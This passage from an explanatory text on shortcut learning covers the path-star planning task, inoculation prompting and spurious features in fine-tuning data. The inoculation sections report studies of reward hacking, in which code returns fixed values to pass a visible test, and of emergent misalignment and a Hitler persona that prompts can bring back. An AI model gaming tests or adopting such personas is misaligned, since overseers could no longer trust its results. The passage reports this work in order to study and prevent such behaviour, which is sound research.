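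Some models in *Contrast Matters* came to depend on similar examples, but in translation, models trained with randomly chosen examples gradually stopped using context. Given a closely related example at test time, they did worse than models fine-tuned without any examples. Training with a mixture of similar and random examples, including some prompts with one similar example among random ones, largely avoided both problems. The models then had to learn the task for cases where the examples didn't help, and to recognise when an example was worth using.

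## Path-finding with the earlier steps given away

In the shadowing experiment, a news item placed before the questions gave away the answers. The first part of an answer can also give away the rest. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a path-finding task in which the earlier steps give away every step but one, and models fail to learn that one step.

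### The path-star task

A path-star graph consists of numbered points, called nodes, on several arms of equal length that start from one centre. This example has three arms and its centre is node 4:

```
4 → 7  → 12 → 31
4 → 25 → 9  → 18
4 → 16 → 3  → 40
```

The prompt lists the links in random order, then names the centre and a goal at the end of one arm:

```
9→18, 4→7, 3→40, 25→9, 12→31, 4→16, 7→12, 4→25, 16→3; start 4, goal 18
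```

The model has to write the path 4, 25, 9, 18. The numbers and the order of the links change from one example to the next, so it needs a general method. An easy one is to work backwards from the goal. Only one link leads to 18, and it comes from 9. Only one leads to 9, and it comes from 25, which is next to the centre.

### How teacher forcing gives the path away

Language models normally learn by teacher forcing. For each token of the answer, the model receives all the correct earlier tokens as input, even if it would have written something else. After training, it has only its own earlier answer tokens to build on. The table shows the example under teacher forcing.

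| Path so far | Next node | Links that start from the latest node |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 4→7, 4→25, 4→16 |
| 4, 25 | 9 | 25→9 |
| 4, 25, 9 | 18 | 9→18 |

After the first step, the model can use an induction head to find the one link that starts from the latest node and copy the node at its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat does not work for the first step, because three links start from the centre.

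Copying is easy to learn, so the loss on the later steps soon falls to almost zero and their gradients vanish, as they do in contextual shadowing. The model could have learned from those steps to work backwards. To predict 9 without being given 25, for example, it would have to find the node that leads to 18. Once it can copy, it has only the first step from which to learn the whole method.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that one step gives the model too little to learn from. Suppose that working backwards takes four operations and that the model has ten candidates for each, such as finding a node in the list and taking the number before it. There are 10,000 combinations, and a single wrong operation makes the answer no better than a guess, so the loss is no lower with three operations right than with none. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn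 the first step grows exponentially with the length of the path.

### Accuracy no better than chance

They trained two transformers, including the pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, a model with a different design. Each learned from 200,000 examples. The table shows GPT-2 large's accuracy on new graphs with five nodes in each path, including the centre.

| Training | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
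| Teacher forcing | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% |
| First step only | 50.2% | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Correct earlier steps hidden | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| Path written from goal to centre | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

With teacher forcing, accuracy was about one divided by the number of arms, the same as choosing an arm at random. The other two models did no better. All three had fitted these training sets perfectly, so they must have memorised the first steps of the training paths. To confirm that the models were copying, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave each one a random first node and let it continue. GPT-2 large followed that arm to its end at least 99.8% of the time, whether or not the arm led to the goal.

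Averaging accuracy over steps would hide much of this failure. With five arms, a model that guesses the first node and copies the other three gets 80% of the steps right under teacher forcing, but only 20% of the paths right when it generates them on its own.

The second row of the table shows that the first step is also hard to learn by itself. The cheat therefore harms training by using up the training signal from the later steps, not by drawing the model away from a solution it would otherwise have found.

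For the third row, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct earlier steps with an uninformative token. GPT-2 large then learned the nodes nearest the goal first and worked back towards the centre. But this training failed completely with 20 arms, or with two arms and 20 nodes in each path, and the smaller transformer learned only the simplest graph. Writing the path backwards was much easier, because every step then has only one possible link.

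### A correct rule and no distribution shift

The Clever Hans cheat differs from the grass rule for cows because it uses relevant information correctly. The latest node and the list of links determine the next node, both in training and in use, whereas grass does not make an animal a cow. The latest node is therefore a core feature for the later steps. But the copying rule ignores the goal, so it continues a wrong arm as accurately as the right one.

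The failure also requires no distribution shift. A cow classifier that relies on grass does well on new photographs with the usual backgrounds, but the path-star models failed on new graphs with the same number of arms, path length and range of node numbers as in training. More data of the same kind would not remove the cheat, because copying fits the later steps of every example.

Training and use do differ in whether the earlier steps come from the correct answer or from the model. A common criticism of language models is that this difference lets small errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of error, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one. But accumulation cannot explain the path-star result, because the models go wrong at the first step, before they have written anything that could mislead them. Given the right first node, they nearly always finish the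 path.

### Frydenlund's changes to the task

Bachmann and Nagarajan see the result as evidence against training models only to predict the next token. They conjecture that the result extends to tasks such as writing stories, where an author must plan the resolution before writing the conflict. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes this by showing that small changes make the path-star task learnable. Frydenlund calls the problem "supervision adulteration" because the correct earlier steps are extra supervision that spoils the useful supervision in the later ones.

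Frydenlund trained small transformers from scratch on 100 million freshly generated examples, which made memorisation useless. With the task otherwise unchanged, no run succeeded on any of the eight graph sizes. The table shows the share of runs, normally five per setting, that exceeded 95% accuracy after each change.

| Change | 5 arms, 5-node paths | 5 arms, 7-node paths | 3 arms, 9-node paths |
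|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| List each arm's links in order | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Hide some of the earlier steps | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Rank all the remaining nodes | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Train mostly on branching trees | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Vary the position of the goal | 40% | 40% | not tested |
| Vary the length of the arms | 100% | 0% | 20% |

The ranking method adds a second loss, which trains the model to score the remaining nodes of the path in order and above all other nodes. The other changes keep ordinary next-token prediction.

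The last two rows are the most informative about the cause, because they leave the cheat fully available. When the goal varies in the example graph, the goal in the prompt is sometimes 25 or 9 instead of 18. If the goal is 25, it is also the first step. The model has to work back one link from 9 and two links from 18, so it can learn the hard problem through easier ones. Frydenlund concludes that the model needs this kind of decomposition and that blocking the cheat is unnecessary. Bachmann and Nagarajan's results fit this view. Training on the first step alone fails, even though it removes the cheat, and it provides no easier problems. Hiding the earlier steps does both, so its success does not show which of the two matters.

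Listing the links in order fits less well, since it helped on small graphs without providing easier problems. Frydenlund attributes the improvement to removing a separate difficulty. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so when the links are shuffled, the model has to learn different procedures depending on which of two links comes first.

Other results suggest that the hard part is connecting the two ends of an arm, not choosing between arms. In one test, models had to begin by writing down the first and last node of every arm, which involves no choice of path. They learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. They could identify the first nodes and the last nodes but could not match them.

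These results refute the claim that next-token training cannot solve the task, but they do not provide a dependable solution. All the methods did worse as the graphs grew, and Frydenlund could not explain why decomposition is necessary. Success also depended on minor details of the setup. Varying the goal worked in 16 of 20 runs on the smallest graphs, but in only 3 of 20 when the dataset was fixed, the node numbers had a wider range and the goal came after the list of links, as in the original experiment.

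### Predicting more than the next token

Another remedy is to train a model to predict several tokens at once. DeepSeek-V3, a large model from 2024, used a version of this method. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to predict just one extra token produced 100% accuracy on graphs with two arms and five-node paths, using 500,000 training examples, while next-token training stayed at 50%. The model made the extra prediction only during training, and the finished model still wrote one token at a time.

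They analysed how this works in a simplified two-layer transformer on paths of three nodes. From the centre, the token after next is the goal, which is already in the prompt. Learning to predict that token as well therefore trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then learn to find the node that leads to it. With next-token training, the two layers have to learn their parts together from one signal.

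Huang and colleagues also tested trees that branch at every step, so that the latest node never determines the next one. On these trees, next-token training improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, so its advantage does not come only from blocking the cheat. The benefit varied on other problems. Predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% at finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, but only from 60.3% to 64.9% on arithmetic puzzles with a target number.

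Predicting exact tokens far ahead can be too difficult to help. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) instead trained models to rank tokens by how soon they will appear, much like Frydenlund's ranking method. This solved star graphs on which both next-token and multi-token training failed. Ranking also helped on ordinary text. At 7 billion parameters, it beat next-token training on seven of nine standard tests, while multi-token training beat next-token training on only two.

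Other researchers have changed the input or the order of the text. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) adds extra tokens to the input and trains the model to predict further ahead from them, which let GPT-2 large solve several star graphs. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps teacher forcing but inserts later parts of the path into the training text, and reports that larger models got better at planning ahead.

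Masked diffusion models can fill in tokens in any order, so they can start near the goal. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that a left-to-right model has to trace the whole arm before it writes the first node. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), diffusion models solved five-arm graphs on which a left-to-right model's accuracy stayed at one in five, but their training was unstable.

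### The same task with the graph in the weights

The first step is much easier to learn if the graph is in the model's weights instead of its prompt. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) used one fixed graph for all their examples in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained a model on every link, in both directions, and on the paths to some of the goals. They then tested it on goals whose paths it had never seen, with only the goal in the prompt.

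Next-token training succeeded, reaching up to 100% accuracy on the first step in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. It succeeded even when the only path-finding examples were first steps for 75% of the goals, although this kind of training had failed when the graph was in the prompt. The model represented nodes on the same arm similarly, so it could choose the first node by comparing each candidate with the goal instead of tracing the links one by one. These similar representations also appeared after training on the links alone, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues could not fully explain why.

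A fixed graph gives the model time to build such representations, but in the original task every prompt contains a new graph, so the result does not solve the original problem. It does show that a model can learn the first step without any training signal from the later ones.

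## Using context in training to keep a trait from being learned

In contextual shadowing and the path-star task, helpful text in the training input removes the signal for something the model should learn. The same effect can be useful when the training data also teach something unwanted. For example, coding solutions may teach both Python and cheating on tests. Inoculation prompting leaves the answers unchanged but adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompts. When the fine-tuned model is run without the instruction, it shows the trait less than a model trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the method and published it in papers that share the title *Inoculation Prompting*.

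### Spanish answers in capital letters

Tan and colleagues began with a toy experiment on GPT-4.1. They rewrote all the answers to a set of short maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters, fine-tuned the model on these answers, and then tested it on unrelated chat requests. The table shows how the result depended on the instruction in the training prompt.

| Instruction during training | Spanish in the test | Capitals in the test |
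|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | Almost never | Often |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | Yes | Almost never |

The answers were the same in all three cases and always combined the two traits, so the difference in what the model learned came from the instruction. The separation was imperfect in GPT-4.1, because naming Spanish in the instruction also made the model learn capitalization less well. This did not happen when Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B.

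In a second experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without an instruction, the fine-tuned model answered new requests in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When Tan and colleagues added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half only, the model answered in French and never in Spanish. This result is less informative because every training example without an instruction was then in French, so the model could have simply learned to use French when it saw no instruction.

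### Why a requested trait leaves less to learn

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Park and colleagues explain contextual shadowing in the same way, but there the context supplies a fact rather than an instruction to show a trait.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could separate two traits. Suppose the model initially gives Spanish and capitals a probability of 0.01 each, and an instruction raises the probability of the trait it names to 0.99. If the model chooses language and capitals separately, the push towards each trait at the start of training is 1 − p, where p is the trait's probability under the prompt used in training.

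| Instruction during training | Push towards Spanish | Push towards capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Speak Spanish | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Use capitals | 0.99 | 0.01 |

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the idea as a score for each training answer:

score = log(probability with the instruction) − log(probability without it)

The loss with the instruction equals the loss without it minus this score. In the example, the choice of Spanish has a loss of 4.61 nats without the instruction. The instruction lowers this by 4.60, leaving 0.01 for training to reduce.

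If this explanation is right, a sentence in the training prompt should keep a trait from being learned only when it already makes the trait more likely. Tan and colleagues tested this by creating new associations. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish after "You are Bob." and in capitals after "You are Alice." They then trained it on answers that were both Spanish and capitalised, with one of these sentences in the prompt. The sentence about Bob suppressed Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction did, although it had not worked before the model learned the association. The sentence about Alice suppressed capitals less well.

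### Code that passes only the given test

Wichers and colleagues applied the method to reward hacking, in which a model exploits how its success is measured. They trained Qwen2-7B, a model without instruction training, on Python problems that each came with one visible test. The training solutions returned a fixed value that passed this test but did not solve the problem. One inoculation instruction asked for code that would pass the visible test but fail on anything else. They counted a new solution as correct if it passed the visible test and two hidden ones.

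Although every training solution was a cheat, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training with two of the four inoculation instructions. It could still learn from the cheating solutions how to use Python syntax and follow a request. When half the training solutions were correct, the model improved with all four inoculation instructions. Four unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid writing C#, were much less effective.

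The method can also reduce reliance on a spurious feature. In another experiment, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a sentiment score of 3 or 4 in the training data, and all other reviews had a score of 0 to 2. The test data reversed the correlation. Llama 3 8B did much better on the test if its training prompts had stated that reviews mentioning ambiance score higher. The best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation, while a similar statement about food or shoe size helped far less. As with GroupDRO, someone has to identify the spurious feature in advance, but one sentence can replace the label that GroupDRO needs on every example.

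In four of five combinations of model and task, instructions that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training also tended to suppress it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was Qwen2-7B on the coding task, where none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, yet some still suppressed cheating. The surprise explanation could still hold, because an instruction can make cheating more probable without making it common enough to appear in a sample of answers.

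The exact wording also mattered. On a maths task whose training data taught the model to agree with the user, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this tendency, but it was much less effective with "Respond" in place of "Behave". On a rebuilt version of the task, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim, so removing the pressure to learn agreement does not by itself teach a model to correct mistakes.

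### Traits tied to the training prompt

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) argue that part of the effect depends little on what the instruction means. If the same sentence precedes every training example, a model can learn to show the traits only when that sentence is present, which they call conditionalization. Removing the sentence for the test then makes the traits appear weaker, even though the model has learned them. This is similar to context reliance, except that the model ties a habit to the context instead of a fact.

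Riché and Warncke repeated and extended seven experiments based on the two original papers. They compared neutral prompts, a fixed inoculation instruction, thousands of rephrasings of that instruction, and irrelevant sentences such as a fact about Venus. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 on about 10,000 examples to answer in French (the wanted trait) and playfully (the unwanted one). A fixed instruction to be playful suppressed both traits. Some irrelevant sentences also suppressed traits.

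Rephrasing the instruction keeps its meaning but varies its wording. When Riché and Warncke used thousands of versions of the instruction, most of the French returned and playfulness increased only slightly. The model had apparently tied French to the instruction's exact wording. The table shows how strong they judged the evidence to be in each experiment and the effect of rephrasing.

| Experiment | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | Inoculation also suppresses the wanted trait | Effect of rephrasing |
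|---|---|---|---|
| French and playful answers | Strong | Strong | Restored most of the wanted trait |
| Spanish and capitals | None | Strong | Increased both traits |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Restored most of both traits |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Removed the protection |
| Reward hacking in chat | Moderate | Strong | Removed most of the protection |
| Persuasive but toxic replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |
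| Code that passes one test | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

In the experiments on medical advice, insecure code and reward hacking, the "wanted" trait was the narrow behaviour in the data. The unwanted trait was emergent misalignment, a tendency to behave harmfully in general after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour.

Each result comes from a single training run. Rephrasing is also an ambiguous test, because some versions may elicit the trait less strongly and so leave more of it to learn. Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization explains part of the reported effect, but they could not determine how much. They think inoculation, when it works well, also has a real effect, mainly on the unwanted trait.

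They also point out that an instruction asking for exactly what the training answers contain leaves the model almost nothing to learn, so it can block wanted lessons as well as unwanted ones. For example, an instruction to write insecure code may prevent emergent misalignment only because it stops the model from learning much from the code.

If training ties the wanted trait to the prompt, showing that trait under other prompts should help. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues tested this in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), using six setups where 5% of the examples were clean, meaning they showed only the wanted trait. They paired the clean examples with varied ordinary prompts, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training, and kept the inoculation instruction on the rest. On average, the models retained more of the wanted trait and showed less of the unwanted one than with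 standard inoculation. Repeating the clean examples with the inoculation instruction in front helped less, so the varied prompts contributed to the improvement.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

If a model has learned a trait conditionally, the right prompt should bring it back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. When trained without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers when they asked for its name in the format of those 90 examples. They then inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them called themselves Hitler in 1% or less of their answers when the prompt didn't include the instruction.

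When Dubiński and colleagues restored the instruction, the persona returned at a rate of nearly 100% in the models where inoculation had worked. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought it back at substantial rates, though the results varied widely between models. The surprise explanation can account for the first result, but it does not explain why an instruction against the trait also elicits it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that a prompt is more likely to bring a trait back if it produces activations similar to those from the training prompt, and that similar wording only partly predicts whether the trait returns.

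The roleplaying instruction doesn't mention Hitler, so it left much of the training data surprising. Dubiński and colleagues also tested data that an instruction explains better. They had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation instruction, then trained it on those answers with the same instruction. When the test included the instruction, about 12% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with about 22% after training on another model's false answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, this conditional misalignment increased as the training answers became less probable.

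Both explanations may therefore be partly right. A model learns little from behaviour that the instruction already makes probable, but it may learn to respond to the instruction with whatever behaviour remains surprising.

### Neutral prompts and removable weights

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested whether any fixed prompt would protect a model from learning a trait. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers written in an "evil" persona and had another model score the result from 0 to 100. Without protection, the score was 91.9. Adding an instruction to be evil, chosen at random from three for each example, lowered it to 31.5. Random sentences left 97% of the trait in place and neutral instructions left 95%, with each prompt fixed throughout a training run.

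Before fine-tuning, the evil instructions also lowered the average loss on the training answers from 3.70 to 3.36 nats, while neutral instructions raised it to 3.83. These results support the surprise explanation and show that adding an arbitrary sentence to the context is not enough to produce the effect in this setup.

But Grant and colleagues also found signs of conditionalization. When they trained the model on sycophantic answers, single fixed instructions lowered the score from 94.1 to 5.6 on average, while a random choice from three instructions lowered it only to 41.1. If all the instructions ask for the trait about equally strongly, surprise alone does not explain this difference. In the evil-persona experiment, a single instruction also kept the model from learning a harmless habit in the training answers, writing in capitals. Changing the system prompt between training and testing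 removed most of the evil behaviour that remained after inoculation.

A related method, preventative steering, adds a vector that represents the trait to the model's activations during training. It still kept the model from learning the trait at steering strengths that raised the loss. At those strengths, the vector adds more of the trait than the training answers contain, so training pushes against it. A method that supplies a trait during training can therefore work without lowering the loss.

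In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small set of added weights. They first train this adapter on answers that show only the unwanted trait. They then attach it, keep it fixed, and train a second adapter on answers that show both the wanted and the unwanted trait. After training, they remove the first adapter and keep the second. Because this method uses no inoculation prompt, the model can't tie either trait to one.

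Across nine setups, the basic version of this method strongly suppressed unwanted traits but retained less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. The averages had wide margins of error. The method also worked in three setups where instructions had failed to elicit the trait. In one, the training answers were in French encoded with a cipher that the model could not produce on request, and the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher.

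Attaching the adapter lowered the starting loss in most setups, which fits the surprise explanation. A random adapter of the same magnitude gave almost no protection. An adapter for an unrelated trait reduced both traits somewhat, but it suppressed the unwanted trait less than the matching adapter did. Riché and colleagues suggest that this reduction in both traits may be conditionalization on the adapter itself.

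These results also weaken the explanation that an inoculation instruction works by telling the model that the behaviour is acceptable during training, because an adapter contains no such message. However, all these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. A model's understanding of its situation might matter more in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own answers and training rewards the successful ones.

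Riché and colleagues then tried prompts that negated the inoculation instruction, copied its structure or shared its keywords. Many of these prompts brought the trait back in models trained with inoculation prompting, but none did so in models trained with the basic adapter method. Those models may still have learned to show the trait when the adapter is present, which the tests could not detect because the researchers had removed the adapter.

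### Separating the two explanations

A clearer test would vary the meaning and the wording of the prompt independently. Researchers could train on the Spanish answers in capital letters with each kind of prompt in the table. They would need rephrasings that raise the probability of Spanish as much as the fixed instruction does, and they can measure this before training.

| Training prompt | Prediction if only surprise matters | Prediction if only fixed wording matters |
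|---|---|---|
| One instruction to speak Spanish | Less Spanish | Less of both traits |
| Many such instructions | Less Spanish | No suppression |
| One irrelevant sentence | No suppression | Less of both traits |
| Many irrelevant sentences | No suppression | No suppression |

Riché and Warncke's results for this dataset match neither column. Their fixed Spanish instruction suppressed both traits, as the wording explanation predicts, but a fixed irrelevant sentence suppressed neither, as the surprise explanation predicts. They suggest that when an instruction already elicits a trait, the model can quickly learn to link the two, which reduces the need to learn the trait in general.

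Another test is to restore the instruction after training. The instruction should elicit the trait more strongly than it did before training if the model learned the trait conditionally, and no more strongly if the model did not learn it. The Hitler experiment suggests conditional learning, since the rate with the instruction was far higher than the rate without inoculation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* provides evidence that conditional learning is not the whole explanation. In three models with 6.9 billion parameters, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and some of the protection remained when the test included the instruction. For adapters, the equivalent test would be to reattach the discarded adapter to the trained model and compare it with the original model carrying the same adapter.

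## Sentence patterns mistaken for subject matter

A model trained with one fixed inoculation instruction can tie a habit to that instruction's exact wording. Ordinary instruction data can create similar ties by accident, because dataset builders often phrase every example of a task the same way. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) tested whether models learn to associate a sentence pattern with a subject area and then answer from the pattern instead of the meaning.

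A pattern, or syntactic template, here means a sequence of parts of speech that occurs often in the data. For example, "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and a participle. If most training questions with this pattern ask which country a place is in, the pattern is a spurious feature. Searching for a particular word could find a trigger word in a prompt's demonstrations, but not a pattern like this.

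The researchers varied the words and the pattern separately, as in these versions of the question.

| Version | Example | Same pattern | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Opposites | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Nonsense | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

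A model that answers "France" to the nonsense version may be responding to the pattern, or it may have memorised that Paris goes with France. To tell these explanations apart, Shaib and colleagues also put the same names into patterns from other subject areas. A model that has only memorised the pair should do equally well with any pattern.

### Training with one pattern for each kind of fact

They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on 21,606 statements of facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, had its own pattern. For countries, one wording was "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]", and the model had to supply the country. All the sentences were equally vague, so no word such as "located" would reveal the subject area. The table shows accuracy when the pattern belonged to the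 right kind of fact ("within") and when it came from another subject area ("across").

| Wording | 1B within | 1B across | 7B within | 7B across | 13B within | 13B across |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 42% | 92% | 51% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 40% | 91% | 43% | 93% | 42% |
| Opposites | 90% | 41% | 90% | 49% | 93% | 56% |
| Nonsense | 24% | 25% | 22% | 27% | 13% | 24% |
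| Paraphrase | 53% | 44% | 75% | 63% | 84% | 50% |

With the training wording, changing the pattern lowered accuracy by 41 to 54 points, with the largest drop in the largest model. Within a subject area, replacing words with synonyms had little effect, but a paraphrase lowered the smallest model's accuracy to 53%. The models had therefore learned more than a particular string of words.

These drops are harder to interpret because the test sentences are vague. In one test, the 7-billion-parameter model completed "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding" with "province", where the expected answer was "Spain". This sentence pattern had appeared with statements about what kind of thing something is, and nothing else in the sentence indicated which fact to give, so following the pattern was reasonable. The experiment shows that models readily learn the link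 between pattern and subject matter, but not that they would follow a pattern when the wording clearly called for something else.

High accuracy on the opposites is also weaker evidence than it seems for Shaib and colleagues' conclusion that sentence structure can override meaning. Their opposite of the country sentence says that a place is perceived "to lack a superficial detachment" from a country, which is close to saying that the place is connected to it. Another of their examples, in which one thing "rarely connects to" another, does reverse the meaning.

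In the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, Zewe reports that models often gave the correct answer even to complete nonsense, but in the study's controlled experiment, the instruction-trained models did so at most 27% of the time. The "Paris clouded" question illustrates the idea but is not typical of the results.

### Tests on released models

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in models that other organisations had trained. They used FlanV2, a collection of instruction data made by inserting examples into a fixed set of templates for each task. Two of its tasks are Sentiment140, which involves judging the attitude of short messages, and e-SNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another.

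The researchers could not tell which templates each model had seen with which examples, so they sorted the templates by the model's answers. If a model answered an item correctly with templates 1, 2 and 4 but not with 3 and 5, they counted the first three as within its learned subject area and the other two as outside it. They left out items that the model answered correctly with every template. They then reworded the templates and tested the model again. The table shows accuracy on the versions reworded with synonyms.

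| Model | Sentiment140, within | Sentiment140, across | e-SNLI, within | e-SNLI, across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% | 48% | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% | 44% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% | 33% | 84% | 81% |

The sorting method alone could produce much of this gap. The "across" templates are the ones the model had already failed on, and a model that fails on a prompt will probably fail again when a few words in the prompt are replaced with synonyms, whatever the reason for the failure. Some of the samples also appear to be tiny, since all of Llama-4-Maverick's "within" scores on Sentiment140 are multiples of one sixth and all of GPT-4o-mini's are multiples of one eighth.

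Shaib and colleagues call their conclusions about GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these data. They interpret Llama's steady e-SNLI scores as a sign of memorised answers. They did not test reasoning models or any remedy, but Zewe reports that they want to study training data with more varied sentence patterns.

In one case, a prompt asked how the attitude of a message would not be labelled. GPT-4o-mini replied "positive" for a message whose correct label was positive, answering the usual question instead of the one in the prompt. Shaib and colleagues also found that reliance on sentence patterns can weaken a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

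Tests of models available in early 2026 show a related weakness with a different kind of cue. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes a benchmark of 142 prompts in which an unstated requirement rules out the obvious answer. For example, a short distance to a car wash suggests walking, but the car has to be there. On prompts with this type of requirement, GPT-5.4 scored 60.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.0% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 57.8%. The average over 14 models was 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% for other types of requirement. Most models did worse when the requirement was removed, so some of their correct answers may have come from assuming by default that such a requirement applies.

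### Planting spurious features in post-training data

The method developers use to adapt a pretrained model could affect which spurious features it learns. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better response in a pair. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains it on responses marked as good or bad.

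They planted a spurious pattern in 10% or 90% of the training data and tested the models on ordinary data. For example, a date might appear in every correct answer to questions about a document but not in the incorrect ones. The table shows how accuracy changed between the two levels, averaged over Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

| Task and planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
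|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, good answers contain a common word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths, correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents, good answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents, answers come late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Documents, preferred response is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

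The planted words and dates made almost no difference. The largest drop came from data in which most of the preferred responses were refusals. That is a less subtle cue, since a model trained to imitate refusals will refuse more often. On two other tasks, which required every sentence to end with a particular word, most scores were close to zero at both levels.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are relatively robust in maths and that supervised fine-tuning is stronger on questions about documents. However, they ran supervised fine-tuning for three passes over the data and DPO for one, with a learning rate about one seventh as large. DPO's accuracy on document questions at the 10% level was also nearly the same for every planted pattern, between 30.5% and 31.1%. DPO may have seemed robust because it changed the models less. The comparison does not include the models'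 scores before training, which would help settle this.

DPO can certainly learn a spurious feature. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, analyse a simplified model in which the preference for one response over another is

margin = β × (core weights · core difference + spurious weights · spurious difference)

where β is a constant and each difference compares the features of the two responses. Training raises the margin in favour of the preferred response. The spurious weights can help to do this if preferred responses have more of the spurious feature, or if that feature varies together with the core features. Both conditions are properties of the source of the data, so collecting more comparisons from the same source does not remove the reliance.

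Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in the spurious feature. The training data name either response as the winner with equal probability, so any preference between them raises the average loss. If the model already has a margin of m between the two, the push on the spurious weights is

push = (β / 2) × tanh(m / 2) × spurious difference

This is zero when the model has no preference and 7.6 times as strong at a margin of 2 as at a margin of 0.2, so ties on which the model has a strong preference tend to be the most useful. Moya and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, which had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating mattered, but details such as the age of the building were also correlated with the better hotel in training. When the test reversed that correlation, 500 ties with the largest margins gave 92.1%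 accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties.

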